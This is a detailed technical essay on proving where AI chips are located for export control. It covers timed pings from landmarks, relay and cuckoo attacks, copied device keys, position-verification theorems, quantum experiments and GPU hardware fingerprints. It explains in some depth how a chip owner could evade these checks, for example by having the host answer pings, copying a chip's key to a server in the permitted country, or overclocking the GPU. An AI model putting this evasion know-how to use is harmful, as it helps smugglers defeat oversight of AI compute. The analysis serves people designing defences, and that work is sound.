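Published descriptions often do not make clear which design they describe. In the IAPS-based outline, the chip proves its identity while opening an encrypted connection, and each landmark then sends about 20 pings. Since the CPU runs the protocol, the keys for that connection would normally be in the CPU's memory. The rule that the CPU should only relay signed messages suggests that the GPU should sign the ping replies, but the steps for measuring delay do not include a signature.

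*The Chip Security Act* (American Security Fund and GeoComply, 2026) describes a similar sequence. The chip signs a challenge, the valid signature lets it connect to a network of trusted servers, and those servers ping it. The paper says it is "physically impossible" to make a chip appear closer than it is. That is correct if the chip itself must answer the pings and the distance limit is calculated using the speed of light in a vacuum, but not if the host can answer for the chip. GeoComply sells location checks, and a buyer should ask which machine holds the key for the timed message.

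### The cuckoo attack

In 2008, the computer scientist Bryan Parno described the same weakness in ordinary PCs. Many PCs contain a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that can sign a report of the software the machine has started. Suppose your PC is infected and you ask its TPM for such a report. The malware forwards your request to the attacker's computer, which runs clean software. Its TPM signs an accurate report of that software, and you conclude that your PC is clean. Parno called this a cuckoo attack, after the bird that lays its eggs in other birds' nests.

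If the host holds the session key, a GPU in Shanghai can sign a statement for a server in Tokyo in the same way. The signature is genuine, so the landmark can identify the GPU that signed the statement, but it can't verify that this GPU is in the machine that answers the pings.

Parno considered printing a code for the TPM's public key on the outside of the PC, so that a user could check which TPM had answered. The verifier can already get that information from a registry of AI chips, but it doesn't help here because the correct chip is answering, just from the wrong location.

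The GPU could also sign the session key on its first day in Tokyo and leave the country the next day, while the host stays behind and keeps answering the checks. If the key never expired, the host would pass every check for years.

Making the session key expire every hour would expose a GPU that had been destroyed or switched off, but it would not stop a relay. Designers of related systems also require fresh evidence. *V-GAP* (2026), a draft internet standard for proving that a workload runs on an approved machine in an approved area, uses a fresh random number to tie each new identity to a particular round of attestation. However, a GPU in Shanghai can renew an hourly session key through the relay, because nobody times the renewal. If the verifier did time it, the renewal would be the location check, and the pings in between would add nothing.

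### Terrorist fraud

With a session key in the host, the relay resembles terrorist fraud more than mafia fraud. In terrorist fraud, the distant card helps an accomplice near the door by providing enough to answer this time, without giving up its long-term key. The GPU only follows its firmware, but the host can likewise answer without the GPU's long-term key.

Reid and colleagues published a defence for cards in 2007. The card prepares two lists of answer bits, and each bit from the verifier decides which list supplies the next answer. An accomplice needs both lists to answer reliably. The card produces the second list by encrypting its long-term key with the first, so anyone who has both lists can recover that key. A cardholder who might help an accomplice once would probably hesitate if doing so let the accomplice impersonate the card from then on.

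For AI chips, this defence would backfire. The accomplice is the owner's own host computer, and a check built on the card protocol would give it the device key, which a smuggler would want. The verifier needs a design in which the host never receives anything that can answer the timed challenge.

### Putting the session key in a protected part of the CPU

A trusted execution environment might keep the session key in the host but out of the owner's reach. Many server CPUs offer such an environment, whose memory even the operating system can't read. In confidential computing mode, the H100's driver runs inside one and shares an encrypted session with the GPU.

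This stops the owner's software from copying the key, but the owner also has physical access to the hardware. *Flashbots attestation verification now supports Google Cloud 'provenance checks'* explains that physical attacks, such as inserting a device between the processor and its memory, are generally out of scope for these environments. Tee and Happel cite an Nvidia white paper showing that the company didn't design confidential computing on its GPUs to withstand advanced attacks by someone with physical access either.

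Cloud customers can get around this by trusting the company that houses the machine. Flashbots, which builds software for the Ethereum blockchain, added checks that a machine is in Google's cloud, because the guarantees hold only if the host company is honest and guards its servers. An export verifier often can't assume this, since the company housing the GPU may be the one under suspicion.

Even if the session key were perfectly protected, the delay check would locate only the CPU. The GPU could still be elsewhere unless something measured the delay between the two.

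### A fast reply that only the GPU can give

The echo design resembles Brands and Chaum's protocol, which also times quick, unsigned replies and checks a signature afterwards. That protocol is safe against relays because each quick reply depends on a secret inside the card, whereas an echo depends on no secret.

A GPU could do the same with one long number in place of many single bits:

1. The GPU picks a secret random number m and keeps it inside the chip.
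2. The landmark sends its challenge c and starts the clock.
3. The GPU immediately returns r = c ⊕ m, which means that it flips each bit of c where m has a 1. The landmark stops the clock.
4. The GPU signs c and m together, at its leisure.
5. The landmark checks the signature and confirms that c ⊕ m equals the r it received.

A host in Tokyo that doesn't know m has to guess r, a 128-bit number, and has almost no chance of guessing correctly. It could send the GPU an invented challenge in advance and work out m from the reply. But the GPU uses each m only once, so it would sign the invented challenge, and the landmark would reject the signature.

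Flipping bits takes far less time than signing, so the reply's timing depends almost entirely on the path. The GPU still has to handle the challenge itself, which may mean waiting for a busy part of the chip.

A session key is also safe if it never leaves the chip, as in 5G CATS. But the landmark cannot distinguish a session key held in the chip from one held in the host, so it needs some assurance about where the key is. The device key could provide that assurance if the firmware certified only session keys that it had generated itself and would not export.

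Any of these designs would need new firmware. James Petrie told AI Frontiers that an update would be enough and would not be very much work. Avellar puts the development cost at under $1 million and lists what the update should contain: a unique, securely stored key for each chip, software to communicate with the landmarks, and a limited interface through which the rest of the chip can receive challenges and return responses. For security, that interface should only accept a random number and return a signature or a masked reply, and it should have no command that lets the host obtain a lasting key.

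### When signing time becomes slack

If the GPU signs every challenge, the measured delay includes the signing time. The verifier can subtract this time if it is constant.

But suppose signing takes anywhere from 50 to 60 ms. The verifier can safely subtract only 50, so an honest chip may look up to 1,000 km farther away than it is. If the verifier raises the time limit by 10 ms to let every honest reply pass, a relay can use the same 10 ms whenever the GPU happens to sign quickly. At 100 km per millisecond, the variation turns into distance as follows:

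| Variation in signing time | Relay distance it could hide |
|---|---|
| 0.1 ms | 10 km |
| 1 ms | 100 km |
| 10 ms | 1,000 km |
| 200 ms | 20,000 km, or anywhere on Earth |

The TPMs of Parno's time often took several hundred milliseconds to sign a report. A fairly modest variation in signing time could hide the delay added by a relay on another continent.

Nobody seems to have published how long the signature alone takes on a Hopper or Blackwell GPU (the generations that include the H100 and the B200), or how much that time varies. A complete attestation on an H100 or H200 can take 45 to 60 seconds on the first run and 30 seconds or more on later runs. Converted directly to distance, 45 seconds would allow a relay 4.5 million km long.

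Most of that time is probably spent on work other than signing. On the first run, the software downloads files of reference values to compare with the GPU's firmware and also contacts Nvidia's servers. The landmark can do such work before starting the clock or after stopping it. The GPU should also sign as little as possible while the clock runs. A full attestation report includes measurements of the firmware, but a location check needs only the random number, and the verifier can ask for the firmware report separately. Both signatures must come from the same device key, because the firmware report contains no timing evidence and has to be linked to the timed reply.

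The variation in signing time that a verifier can tolerate depends on the site. In Tokyo, an honest reply takes 0.8 ms to travel and the limit is 10.8 ms, so the chip would pass even if signing took 10 ms and the limit included no allowance for it. In Gdansk, the limit is 1.2 ms, which leaves 0.4 ms for signing. If signing takes longer than that, the verifier must subtract the fastest possible signing time, and the honest chip passes only if its actual signing time is within 0.4 ms of that minimum.

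As with congestion, repeating the challenge helps only if slow signatures are occasional. A GPU under heavy load for days might sign slowly every time.

The owner may also be able to speed up the signature. Tee and Happel raise this problem for a different kind of reply, in which the GPU runs a calculation that depends on its physical quirks. An adversary might run the chip above its normal clock speed, finish early and use the saved time for a longer path. The same would apply to signatures if the signing circuit shared a clock that the owner could adjust. If signing normally took 10 ms, making it 5% faster would save 0.5 ms, enough for 50 km of relay. The verifier should therefore subtract the shortest signing time the hardware could achieve, not the shortest observed in normal use.

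### CPUs packaged with the GPU

Some newer products mount the CPU and GPU on one module. Nvidia's Grace Hopper, for example, joins a Hopper GPU to an Arm-based CPU over a very fast link. The IAPS-based outline counts the shared module as additional security because the two processors can't be far apart.

Nobody could leave the module's CPU in Tokyo and move its GPU to Shanghai without breaking the module. So if a timed reply could come only from that CPU, it would also locate the GPU.

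An ordinary session key doesn't meet that condition. The owner runs the software on the CPU and could copy the key to any other server, even though the CPU and GPU share a module. The design works only if the key is confined to hardware on the module, in which case the key might as well be in the GPU. The design doesn't help with H100s in ordinary servers, which plug in as separate parts.

### A trusted device beside the chip

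Researchers have also tried to stop cuckoo attacks by timing the security chip from nearby. Fink and colleagues (2011) used a smart card to request signed reports from a PC's TPM and compared readings of the TPM's own time counter from before and after. If the request had to travel over a data link to another machine, the answer took too long. Tests on real TPMs showed that the approach was feasible despite the chips' slow signatures.

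ProximiTEE (Dhar et al., 2020) applies the idea to Intel's SGX, a trusted execution environment. The user plugs a small trusted device into the computer. The device sends challenges to the protected program and checks that the replies arrive fast enough to have come from the same computer. It repeats the check periodically, and unplugging the device ends the program's access to the user's secrets. In experiments, timing reliably distinguished a program on the same machine from one on another machine that malware reached through a relay. ProximiTEE also considers an attacker with a leaked attestation key who can imitate the program locally. Timing doesn't help against this attack, so the paper proposes booting the whole computer from the trusted device instead.

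Bill Foster, a US congressman who co-sponsored the Chip Security Act, wants something similar for AI chips. In *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment*, he argues that a GPU can prove its location only with a "trusted sentinel module", an electronic device that the verifier trusts. He describes a data center in Singapore that passed an inspection by Nvidia but was empty when the inspectors returned a week or two later. A device that checked the GPUs every few minutes would have detected their removal.

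The trusted device could also be another AI chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a secure processor called flexHEG for AI chips, and suggests that one flexHEG device could serve as the landmark for another. At short range, the measurement could be very precise. For location alone, the chip would need only a reliable way to prove its identity, not the rest of the flexHEG design, though stronger physical protection for its key would make the result more trustworthy.

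A local device would split the measurement into two checks. The landmark would time the device's replies over the internet, and the device would time the GPU's replies over cables inside the building. If the first check puts the device within 80 km of the landmark and the second puts the GPU within 10 km of the device, the GPU is within 90 km of the landmark. The device could run thousands of local checks a day without any internet congestion, so it would soon record the GPU's fastest reply. A variation of 0.1 ms would still leave 10 km of uncertainty, but that is precise enough to tell Tokyo from Shanghai.

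The GPU still has to sign its replies to the local device. If the host could answer the device with a session key, the cuckoo attack would work inside the building just as it does over the internet. ProximiTEE assumes that the person who plugs in the device is honest and that only the computer's software is hostile. The owner of a data center under suspicion could move the device or open it. The landmark's timing would reveal a move to Shanghai, but protecting against physical tampering would require sealed hardware and occasional inspections.

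## A copied key answering from the permitted country

A signature from the GPU's device key is good evidence of the GPU's location only if nothing else can produce that signature. Suppose the owner has a copy of the key on an ordinary server in Tokyo. The landmark there sends a fresh challenge, and the server signs it without forwarding anything to the GPU. A valid reply arrives after about 1 ms, well within the 10.8 ms limit, even though the GPU could be in Shanghai or switched off.

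A server in the permitted country that holds a copy of the chip's key can answer the verifier itself, which avoids the delay of relaying the challenge to the distant chip. The server can meet any time limit that an honest GPU in the next rack could meet, even if the verifier uses the speed of light in a vacuum to set the limit. Adding landmarks or repeating the check doesn't help, because each measurement still only gives the distance to the server. The server may even respond faster than an honest GPU, because it has no other work to slow it down.

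The masked reply from the previous section fails in the same way, since the server can pick its own secret number and sign it afterwards. A session key that expires every hour also fails, because whoever holds the device key can sign a new one. If the device key has leaked, the distance bound is still correct, but it applies to whichever machine answered with a copy of the key.

### Why timing needs a secret

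In 2009, Chandran, Goyal, Moriarty and Ostrovsky proved that verifiers cannot confirm someone's position by timing alone if several cheats work together and the person has no secret that distinguishes them from anyone else. *Position-Based Quantum Cryptography* (Buhrman, Chandran and colleagues, 2010) traces this result to a cheat's ability to keep a message and also send a copy to a partner.

The proof is easiest to follow on a straight line. Two landmarks are 600 km apart, and the prover claims to be halfway between them. Each landmark sends a random number, and the prover must combine the two numbers by a public rule and return the answer to both. All signals travel at the speed of light, 300 km per millisecond, and computing takes no time.

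Now suppose that nobody is at the halfway point. One colluder is 60 km west of it and another is 60 km east.

| Time | With an honest prover | With two colluders |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | Both landmarks send their numbers | Both landmarks send their numbers |
| 0.8 ms | The numbers are still on their way | Each colluder receives the nearer landmark's number, keeps it and sends a copy to the other |
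| 1.0 ms | The prover has both numbers and sends the answer | The copies cross at the empty halfway point |
| 1.2 ms | The answer is 60 km from the halfway point in each direction | Each colluder has both numbers, works out the answer and sends it to the nearer landmark |
| 2.0 ms | Both landmarks receive the answer | Both landmarks receive the answer |

The landmarks can't distinguish the two cases, because the colluders send their answers at 1.2 ms, when an honest answer would be passing the colluders' positions. A harder calculation wouldn't help, since each colluder has the same information as the honest prover and can do the same work.

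Extra landmarks don't help either, however many are added. In *Position-Based Cryptography*, a student report that works through the proof in three dimensions, Helbing and Kuipers (2014) put one colluder on the line between each landmark and the claimed position, all at the same distance α from that position, so no two colluders are more than 2α apart. Each colluder holds its landmark's message just long enough that its copies reach the others after the time light takes to travel 2α, which is when an honest answer would pass.

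The colluders' attack fails if the answer also depends on a secret that only the honest prover has. They can still exchange the random numbers in time, but they can't work out the answer. The prover and the verifiers have to agree on the secret beforehand. According to *Towards experimental demonstration of quantum position verification using true single photons* (2025), this requires physical contact. For AI chips, that contact happens at the factory, when the manufacturer installs the device key.

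### The owner already has the site

A chip owner with a copied key has an easier job than the colluders in the proof, who have to surround a place they can't enter and coordinate their messages to within microseconds. The owner already controls the approved data center and can put a server there.

The server holding the copied key really is at the claimed site. The theorem concerns cheats who are absent from the claimed place, whereas an export verifier is trying to detect that one particular chip is absent. Even a perfect position check would prove only that something at the data center had answered. This limit also applies to most ways around the theorem, because they are designed to stop people elsewhere from pretending to be at the site.

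*Private proofs of when and where* (2026) lists three settings in which position checks might still be possible: trusted hardware, limits on what attackers can store, and quantum signals.

### Keeping the key inside the chip

Of the three, only trusted hardware directly addresses the problem of the owner's server answering with a copied key. If the key can't leave the GPU, the server can only relay messages to and from it.

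How much protection the key needs depends on who wants to copy it. IAPS describes three classes of adversary. A "minimally adversarial" owner, such as an American technology company, spends little on attacks and badly wants to avoid being caught, so basic security may be enough. A "covertly adversarial" owner, such as a shell company buying for someone else, will spend substantial sums if it can stay hidden, so the hardware or software must be exceptionally secure. An "openly adversarial" state doesn't mind being discovered, so IAPS asks for provable security, which is hard to achieve when the adversary can take the chip to a laboratory.

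Current GPUs probably don't meet this standard, given Tee and Happel's warning about key extraction and the limits Nvidia states on what its Confidential Computing protects against.

Copying keys may still be impractical for a whole shipment. If every GPU has its own key, a smuggler who wants to move 10,000 GPUs has to copy 10,000 keys. Each GPU also has to survive the process, since a copied key is useless to the smuggler if the GPU it came from no longer works. Sharing one key among many chips would remove this protection, because a single copy could then answer for all of them.

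Tamper-resistant hardware can thus be useful even if it can be broken, as long as copying each key costs more than the smuggler gains by moving one GPU. Nobody appears to have published an estimate of that cost.

### Limits on storing and forwarding

Chandran and his colleagues got around their own theorem by assuming that colluders can record and relay only a limited amount of data. Suppose one landmark sends a burst of random data too large for anyone to record, and the other sends a short instruction to use certain parts of it. Someone at the claimed position receives both together and can pick out the right parts as the burst goes by. A colluder nearer the first landmark receives the burst before the instruction, and can neither store the whole burst nor pass it all on.

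Buhrman and colleagues consider this assumption hard to justify in practice. *Quantum position verification* gives the reason that a mirror might forward the burst without storing anything. *Position-Based Cryptography And Multiparty Communication Complexity* (2017) notes that the original security proofs also require that a colluder cannot compute joint functions of the inputs.

AI data centers are an especially bad fit for these limits, because storing and moving enormous amounts of data is a large part of what they do. A server at the approved site also receives the burst and the instruction together, as an honest prover would, so it passes without breaking any of the limits.

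Another idea is to hide a landmark. Colluders who don't know where it is can't time their replies to suit it. Helbing and Kuipers examine a scheme of this kind by Capkun and colleagues (2008), in which the prover's signals must give a distance that fits the claimed position to within an error Δ. If the hidden landmark could be anywhere in a sphere of radius R, and the colluder needs it to be at a distance d, the chance of success is at most

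(6d²Δ + 2Δ³) / R³

With R = 1,000 km, d = 500 km and Δ = 10 km, that is 1.5%. But Chandran and his colleagues showed that colluders who learn whether each attempt passed can search for the landmark, halving the remaining region each time, so twenty attempts narrow it about a millionfold. A verifier would therefore have to keep the results of its checks secret from chip owners, which is difficult if a failure has consequences. Hiding a landmark also doesn't help against a server that really is where it claims to be.

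### Checks with photons

The 2009 proof depends on colluders being able to copy what they receive. Nobody can make a perfect copy of an unknown quantum state, so a colluder who receives one can keep it or send it on, but not both.

Buhrman and colleagues describe a simple version. The west landmark sends a single photon that carries one bit in its polarization, the direction in which its electric field oscillates. The landmark writes the bit in one of two ways, called bases, and measuring the photon in the wrong basis gives a random result. The east landmark tells the prover which basis to use, in a message timed to arrive with the photon. The prover measures the photon in that basis to get the bit, then returns the bit to both landmarks.

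With the same two colluders as before, the photon reaches the western one at 0.8 ms, but the name of the basis doesn't arrive until 1.2 ms. If the western colluder measures the photon immediately, it may use the wrong basis. If it waits for the basis, the bit reaches the west landmark on time, at 2.0 ms, but reaches the east landmark late, at 2.4 ms. Sending the photon on to the eastern colluder instead makes the reply to the west landmark late. The researchers proved that without shared entanglement, colluders succeed at most about 89% of the time in each round, so their chance of passing 100 rounds in a row is at most roughly one in 100,000.

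### The attack by shared entanglement

Two photons are entangled when their measurement results are linked in a way that no classical objects can match. If the colluders share an entangled pair in advance, they can use quantum teleportation to transfer a photon's state to a distant partner.

At 0.8 ms, the western colluder measures the arriving photon together with one half of the entangled pair. This moves the photon's state to the eastern half, possibly altered in a way that depends on the western result. The eastern colluder already knows the basis and measures immediately, getting either the correct bit or its opposite. Each then sends the other what it knows. By 1.2 ms both can tell whether to reverse the bit, and both replies arrive on time.

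Buhrman and colleagues then proved that colluders with enough entanglement can break any position check, quantum or not. Their general attack needs an enormous amount, and later improvements still need an exponential amount. Designers therefore try to increase the entanglement that cheating requires. As the landmarks send longer ordinary messages, colluders need more entanglement, while the honest prover still handles one photon at a time.

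### Two experiments in 2026

*Relativistic Position Verification with Coherent States* (Fan-Yuan, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes a check of this kind, built by a team based at the University of Science and Technology of China. The prover is between two verifiers that are 2 km apart. Each verifier sends 20 bits, and the combined 40 bits select an entry in a table of about a trillion random bits. That entry determines which basis the prover uses. The system runs 2 million rounds a second, so a check of 10 million rounds takes five seconds. All five trials passed. The replies took at most 247.8 nanoseconds longer than light would have needed, which confines the prover to a range of about 74 m.

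The team calculates that colluders would need at least 10 million perfect entangled pairs per second to pass, more than a hundred times what current equipment can deliver.

*Quantum Position Verification with Remote Untrusted Devices* (Kavuri, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment, led by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), that removes the need to trust the quantum equipment. The team placed two verifiers 195 m apart in a NIST building in Colorado. One verifier keeps half of each entangled pair and the prover receives the other half. Random bits from both verifiers determine how the prover measures its half. Over millions of trials, the verifiers run a Bell test, which checks whether the results are more closely linked than classical physics allows. Faulty or rigged quantum equipment makes the test fail, but the verifiers must still trust their own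 clocks and computers.

The prover passed 224 of 232 two-minute runs designed to rule out colluders who shared no entanglement. The team set the pass mark so that such colluders would have at most a 1 in 2⁶⁴ chance of passing. In four-minute runs that also accounted for colluders with very weak entanglement, the prover passed 102 of 103.

That allowance is so small that, as the team acknowledges, colluders could break the version it tested by sharing two pairs per trial, each no more entangled than the pairs the team's own source emits. Each verifier sent only one random bit per trial, and longer challenges would make cheating harder. With 999 bits from each verifier, colluders with fewer than eight qubits (the basic units of quantum information) would need more than 120 quantum operations.

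Kavuri and colleagues call their NIST-led work the first complete demonstration of such a protocol, although the Chinese team also describes its system as complete. Kavuri and colleagues mention an experiment that simulated the distance with spools of fibre, apparently referring to the Chinese system.

### Quantum checks and AI chips

These experiments are far more precise than export enforcement needs, since a check with an error much larger than 74 m could still tell Tokyo from Shanghai. The equipment that achieves this precision is also very different from anything in a GPU. Both teams used superconducting detectors, which need powerful cooling, and fast optical switches driven by high voltages.

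Photons also get lost on the way. The NIST-led check needs the verifier and the prover to detect more than two-thirds of their photons, and the experiment achieved just over 81%. The Chinese team's very low-loss fibre loses 0.142 decibels per kilometre, so about 6 km of extra fibre would bring 81% down to two-thirds. A landmark 79 km away, which is close by the standards of ordinary timing, would get only about 8% of its photons through. Kavuri and colleagues note that a signal confirming when entanglement has arrived would let the verifiers leave out the lost photons, and that quantum repeaters could extend the range. But networks that do this over long distances don't exist yet. NIST physicist Scott Glancy expects practical use to be more than a decade away (Zorz, 2026, *Quantum position verification could lock remote hackers out, NIST shows*).

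Even if all this equipment became cheap, the owner could install a quantum receiver in Tokyo and keep the GPU in Shanghai. Passing the NIST-led check proves that someone made a quantum measurement in the target region. A bank could use that to check whether an order came from inside a branch, but it doesn't identify a GPU.

Kent proposed in 2010 that the prover should have a secret key as well as a position, and that a quantum link could keep extending the key. This could tie the check to a particular device, but only if the owner can't copy the key. The verifier would then rely on tamper-resistant hardware again, and with such hardware, an ordinary timed signature is already precise enough for Tokyo.

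### Signs of a duplicated identity

If timing can't expose a copied key, the verifier has to look for other evidence that two devices share one identity.

The clearest sign of a copied key is its use in two places at once. Suppose a landmark in Tokyo and another in Singapore, some 5,300 km away, both receive valid replies signed with the same GPU's key within a minute, and each reply's delay shows that the sender is within 80 km of the landmark. No single device could have sent both. Commercial attestation might also expose a GPU abroad, if a customer asks to confirm that it is genuine while the server in Tokyo is answering location checks. The verifier would need access to the attestation service's records to notice this.

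Mobile networks have a basic version of such a register. According to IAPS, each phone has a unique number, which the network checks against a list of stolen phones before letting the phone connect. A chip register could block a duplicated key in the same way until the owner presented the GPU and received a new key.

The verifier could make copied keys easier to detect by having each GPU count its signatures and include the count in what it signs. If the GPU and the server with the copied key both sign without coordinating, the same count will soon appear in two different messages. The verifier could also require each GPU to generate a new key from time to time, with the old key used to sign the new one. If the server in Tokyo renews first, the GPU in Shanghai is left with an outdated key, and an inspector who later examines the GPU will find that its key doesn't match the register.

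A careful smuggler can avoid most of this by keeping the distant GPU away from every service that checks its identity. The GPU can still train models, and the register shows only the server in Tokyo, which responds as expected. Signing speed is also weak evidence. A reply that arrives sooner than the GPU could have signed it proves that something else answered, but the server can wait a little before replying.

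A server holding copied keys could answer for a warehouse of replicas like those in the March 2026 indictment. An inspector should therefore disconnect a GPU from the site's network and test it on the inspector's own equipment. The test should include a heavy computation as well as a signature, because a replica could contain a copied key but lack the computing power. Tee and Happel propose identifying each GPU by differences in its hardware instead of a stored key. If this method proved secure, a verifier could do part of the inspection remotely.

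The inspector can test a random sample instead of every GPU. If a tenth of the GPUs are missing, a sample of 30 has about a 96% chance of including at least one of them. If only one in a hundred is missing, the inspector needs a sample of a little over 300 for the same chance. The owner must not know in advance which GPUs the inspector will choose, or when, because a smuggler with a week's notice might be able to bring some of the missing ones back.

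An owner may have legitimate reasons to refuse a surprise visit, such as customers' confidentiality. The verifier could then ask for a few randomly chosen GPUs by serial number, as in Avellar's proposal to have owners send them to an embassy. Refusing that too would be much harder to excuse. The resulting suspicion would seriously harm a covertly adversarial company, which depends on staying hidden. An openly adversarial state could refuse both requests and keep the GPUs running.

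## Identifying a chip by its physical fingerprint

A copied key works as well as the original because a key is only a number. In May 2026, Tee and Happel proposed identifying each GPU by the tiny manufacturing differences between chips of the same model, instead of by a stored key. A physically unclonable function, or PUF, is hardware that turns a challenge into a response specific to that device. If a GPU can serve as one, the owner has no key to copy onto a server in Tokyo.

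### Registration and seeds

Before a GPU goes on sale, the manufacturer or verifier runs a fingerprinting program on it and records the result. Later, a landmark has the GPU run the program again, compares the new fingerprint with the recorded one and times the reply.

If the program gave the same fingerprint every time, the owner could store the fingerprint on a server in Tokyo and move the GPU to Shanghai. The program therefore starts from a seed, a number that changes what it does, and each seed gives a different fingerprint on each GPU. The landmark uses each seed only once and picks it from a range too large for the owner to compute all the fingerprints in advance.

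The seed replaces the random challenge. A landmark with a public key can check a signature on any number, but it can check a fingerprint only for seeds that someone ran on that GPU before the sale. One check a day for five years would use up about 1,800 seeds. At eight runs per seed and 2.9 seconds per run, as in Tee and Happel's test, registration would occupy each GPU for nearly 12 hours. For one check an hour, it would take nearly 12 days.

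The fingerprint records must also stay secret. Publishing public keys does no harm, but someone who stole these records could load them onto a server and use it to impersonate every GPU in them.

### A race between processor units

A GPU contains many processor units that run the same program side by side; the H200 has 132. In the fingerprinting program, the units race to add one to a shared counter, and each records the value it found there. A low value means the unit arrived early. The order of arrival varies from one GPU to another.

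Hohentanner and colleagues had already fingerprinted GPUs with such races in 2025. Tee and Happel made the race depend on a seed that determines which of a unit's threads takes part in each round and how long it waits before joining. The program first warms up the GPU, then runs many rounds, resynchronizing the units at intervals. The combined values from all the units form the fingerprint. Tee and Happel designed this largely by trial and error because the chips' inner workings are proprietary.

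Tee and Happel tested the fingerprint on 24 rented H200s. They ran each GPU ten times with each of two seeds, for a total of 480 runs of about 2.9 seconds each. For each seed on each GPU, eight runs served as the registered record and the other two as later checks. They compared two fingerprints by adding up the differences between their values.

A single run matched the right GPU 98.8% of the time. Occasionally a GPU produced a fingerprint quite unlike its others, but keeping the better match from two runs raised the rate to 100%, with a 95% confidence interval that goes down to 98.5%. A further test with 8 GPUs and 16 seeds confirmed that different seeds give clearly different fingerprints.

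These percentages come from picking the closest match among 24 known GPUs. A location check must also reject a GPU that matches no record, so the verifier needs a limit on how much a fingerprint may differ from the recorded one. Choosing that limit will be harder with a hundred thousand GPUs, because some will have more similar fingerprints than any two of the 24. Tee and Happel expect to need more fingerprints per GPU at that scale.

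### How much distance 2.9 seconds can hide

If the run time varies by 1%, or 29 ms, and the verifier accepts the slowest honest run, then the fastest run can be relayed about 2,900 km and still be accepted, at 10 microseconds per kilometre. That is more than the distance from Tokyo to Shanghai.

Tee and Happel recognise that an inconsistent run time would let an adversary move the chip unnoticed, but they give only an approximate run time of 2.9 seconds and don't report how much it varies. Measurements of other GPU programs suggest that a variation of 1% is a reasonable guess. In *PRISM*, Golden, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) repeated identical matrix multiplications 1,000 times on a typical GPU in Meta's data centers and found variations of 0.98% to 6.46%. Changes in clock speed were a major cause, and 76% of those changes came from temperature limits. *Instruction-Aware Transfer of GPU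 Implementation Crossovers* (2026) reports smaller differences, 0.1% to 0.6%, between the nodes of one machine.

| Variation in run time | Basis | Share of 2.9 seconds | Relay it could hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Smallest difference between nodes | 2.9 ms | 290 km |
| 0.6% | Largest difference between nodes | 17.4 ms | 1,740 km |
| 1% | Assumption used above | 29 ms | 2,900 km |
| 6.46% | Most variable matrix multiplication | 187 ms | 18,700 km |

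None of these figures comes from the fingerprinting program. Its running time may vary less than that of a single multiplication, because random fluctuations partly cancel out over a long run, but a hot GPU could be slow for the whole run.

The running time of a GPU program can vary much less if its designers aim for that. *SAGE* (Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2023) describes a timed challenge to detect altered code on an A100. The challenge took 0.4941 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 0.9 ms. The time limit was set 2.5 standard deviations above the average, which leaves about 2.3 ms, enough to relay the challenge about 230 km. The limit was tight enough to detect a single extra instruction in the program's main loop.

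However, every A100 gives the same answer to that challenge, so a correct answer doesn't identify a particular GPU. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) uses puzzles to estimate how busy a GPU is. These don't identify the GPU either, because an identical one nearby could solve them just as well.

Variation in run time alone need not ruin the check in Tokyo. The verifier can subtract the fastest possible run time, as it would for a signature. With a limit of 10.8 ms and 0.8 ms of travel, an honest GPU passes if its run is within 10 ms of the fastest. If run times were spread evenly over 29 ms, about a third of runs would pass, and the landmark could try again with new seeds. In Gdansk, where the honest chip has only 0.4 ms to spare, about one run in seventy would pass.

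A shorter program would help more. With 1% variation, every honest run would pass in Tokyo if the program took one second or less, but in Gdansk it would have to take 40 ms or less. Since the warm-up doesn't use the seed, the GPU could complete it before the clock starts, though Tee and Happel don't report how long it takes. Running fewer rounds would also save time but might reduce accuracy.

### Overclocking and faster code

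As with signing, the verifier must allow for an owner who speeds up the program. A signal from Shanghai through a relay in Tokyo travels for at least 18.4 ms, so the owner would need to save 7.6 ms, or 0.26% of the program's running time, to meet the 10.8 ms limit.

Slightly raising the clock speed (overclocking) might be enough. For a 2 GHz chip, 0.26% is about 5 MHz, and Golden and colleagues found clock differences of 500 MHz among A100s running the same task. A faster clock might also change the order of the race and expose the owner, but Tee and Happel did not test this.

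Better code could save an owner far more time. Ivanov and colleagues wrote the core of their program directly in the GPU's machine instructions to leave an attacker little to improve, and it ran about 230% faster than the version from Nvidia's own tools. Doubling the speed of the fingerprinting program would save 1.45 seconds, enough for a signal in fibre to circle the Earth seven times.

### Simulating the GPU

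The owner may have the GPU for years and can study its response to any number of seeds. If the owner could use those responses to build a simulation that predicted the fingerprint for a new seed within 2.9 seconds, a server in Tokyo could answer as though it held a copied key. Tee and Happel require that nobody can do this, and say that showing the fingerprint meets this condition would probably take several rounds of attacks and redesign.

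Alpay and Başaran (2026), in *Non-Uniform L2 Cache Latency Across the Streaming Multiprocessors of an NVIDIA L40*, measured how long each of an L40's 142 processor units takes to read from different parts of a shared cache. A formula with two numbers for each unit and two for each part of the cache explained 98% of the variation. The race is a different measurement and may depend on many other factors. But if similar delays decide most of the order, a fairly simple simulation might come close to reproducing it. The simulation wouldn't have to be perfect, because the verifier must already tolerate some noise from the real GPU.

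Tee and Happel suggest developing many fingerprinting programs and keeping some secret. An owner who had learned to simulate all the known programs would still risk failing a check that used a secret one. Each secret program must have run on every GPU before the GPU was sold, or the verifier will have no record to compare with. A program also stops being secret the first time a landmark uses it.

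### Heat and age

Nobody has shown that these fingerprints stay the same for the life of a GPU. Tee and Happel list transport, power cycles and temperature among the things still to test. In Alpay and Başaran's cache measurements, each processor unit's average barely changed during an hour at full load, but the finer details did change. A classifier trained on an idle L40 to recognise individual processor units was right only 8.5% of the time once the GPU was busy, and 91.4% of the time after training on data from the busy GPU.

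A verifier might therefore have to register each GPU both idle and under load, which would lengthen registration further. Slow changes in the fingerprint over the years would cause false alarms unless someone renewed the records. Staff could take new fingerprints when GPUs are returned under the random return requests that Avellar proposes.

### Topology certificates

Alpay and Alpay published a different combination of fingerprints and timing in June 2026. They want cloud customers to be able to check, without relying on Nvidia's keys, that a rented GPU is the advertised model, stays the same physical GPU and is where the provider says it is. Their program maps how long each processor unit takes to read various regions of memory. The map takes about 2.5 seconds to produce and barely changed during six hours at full load on an RTX 5090.

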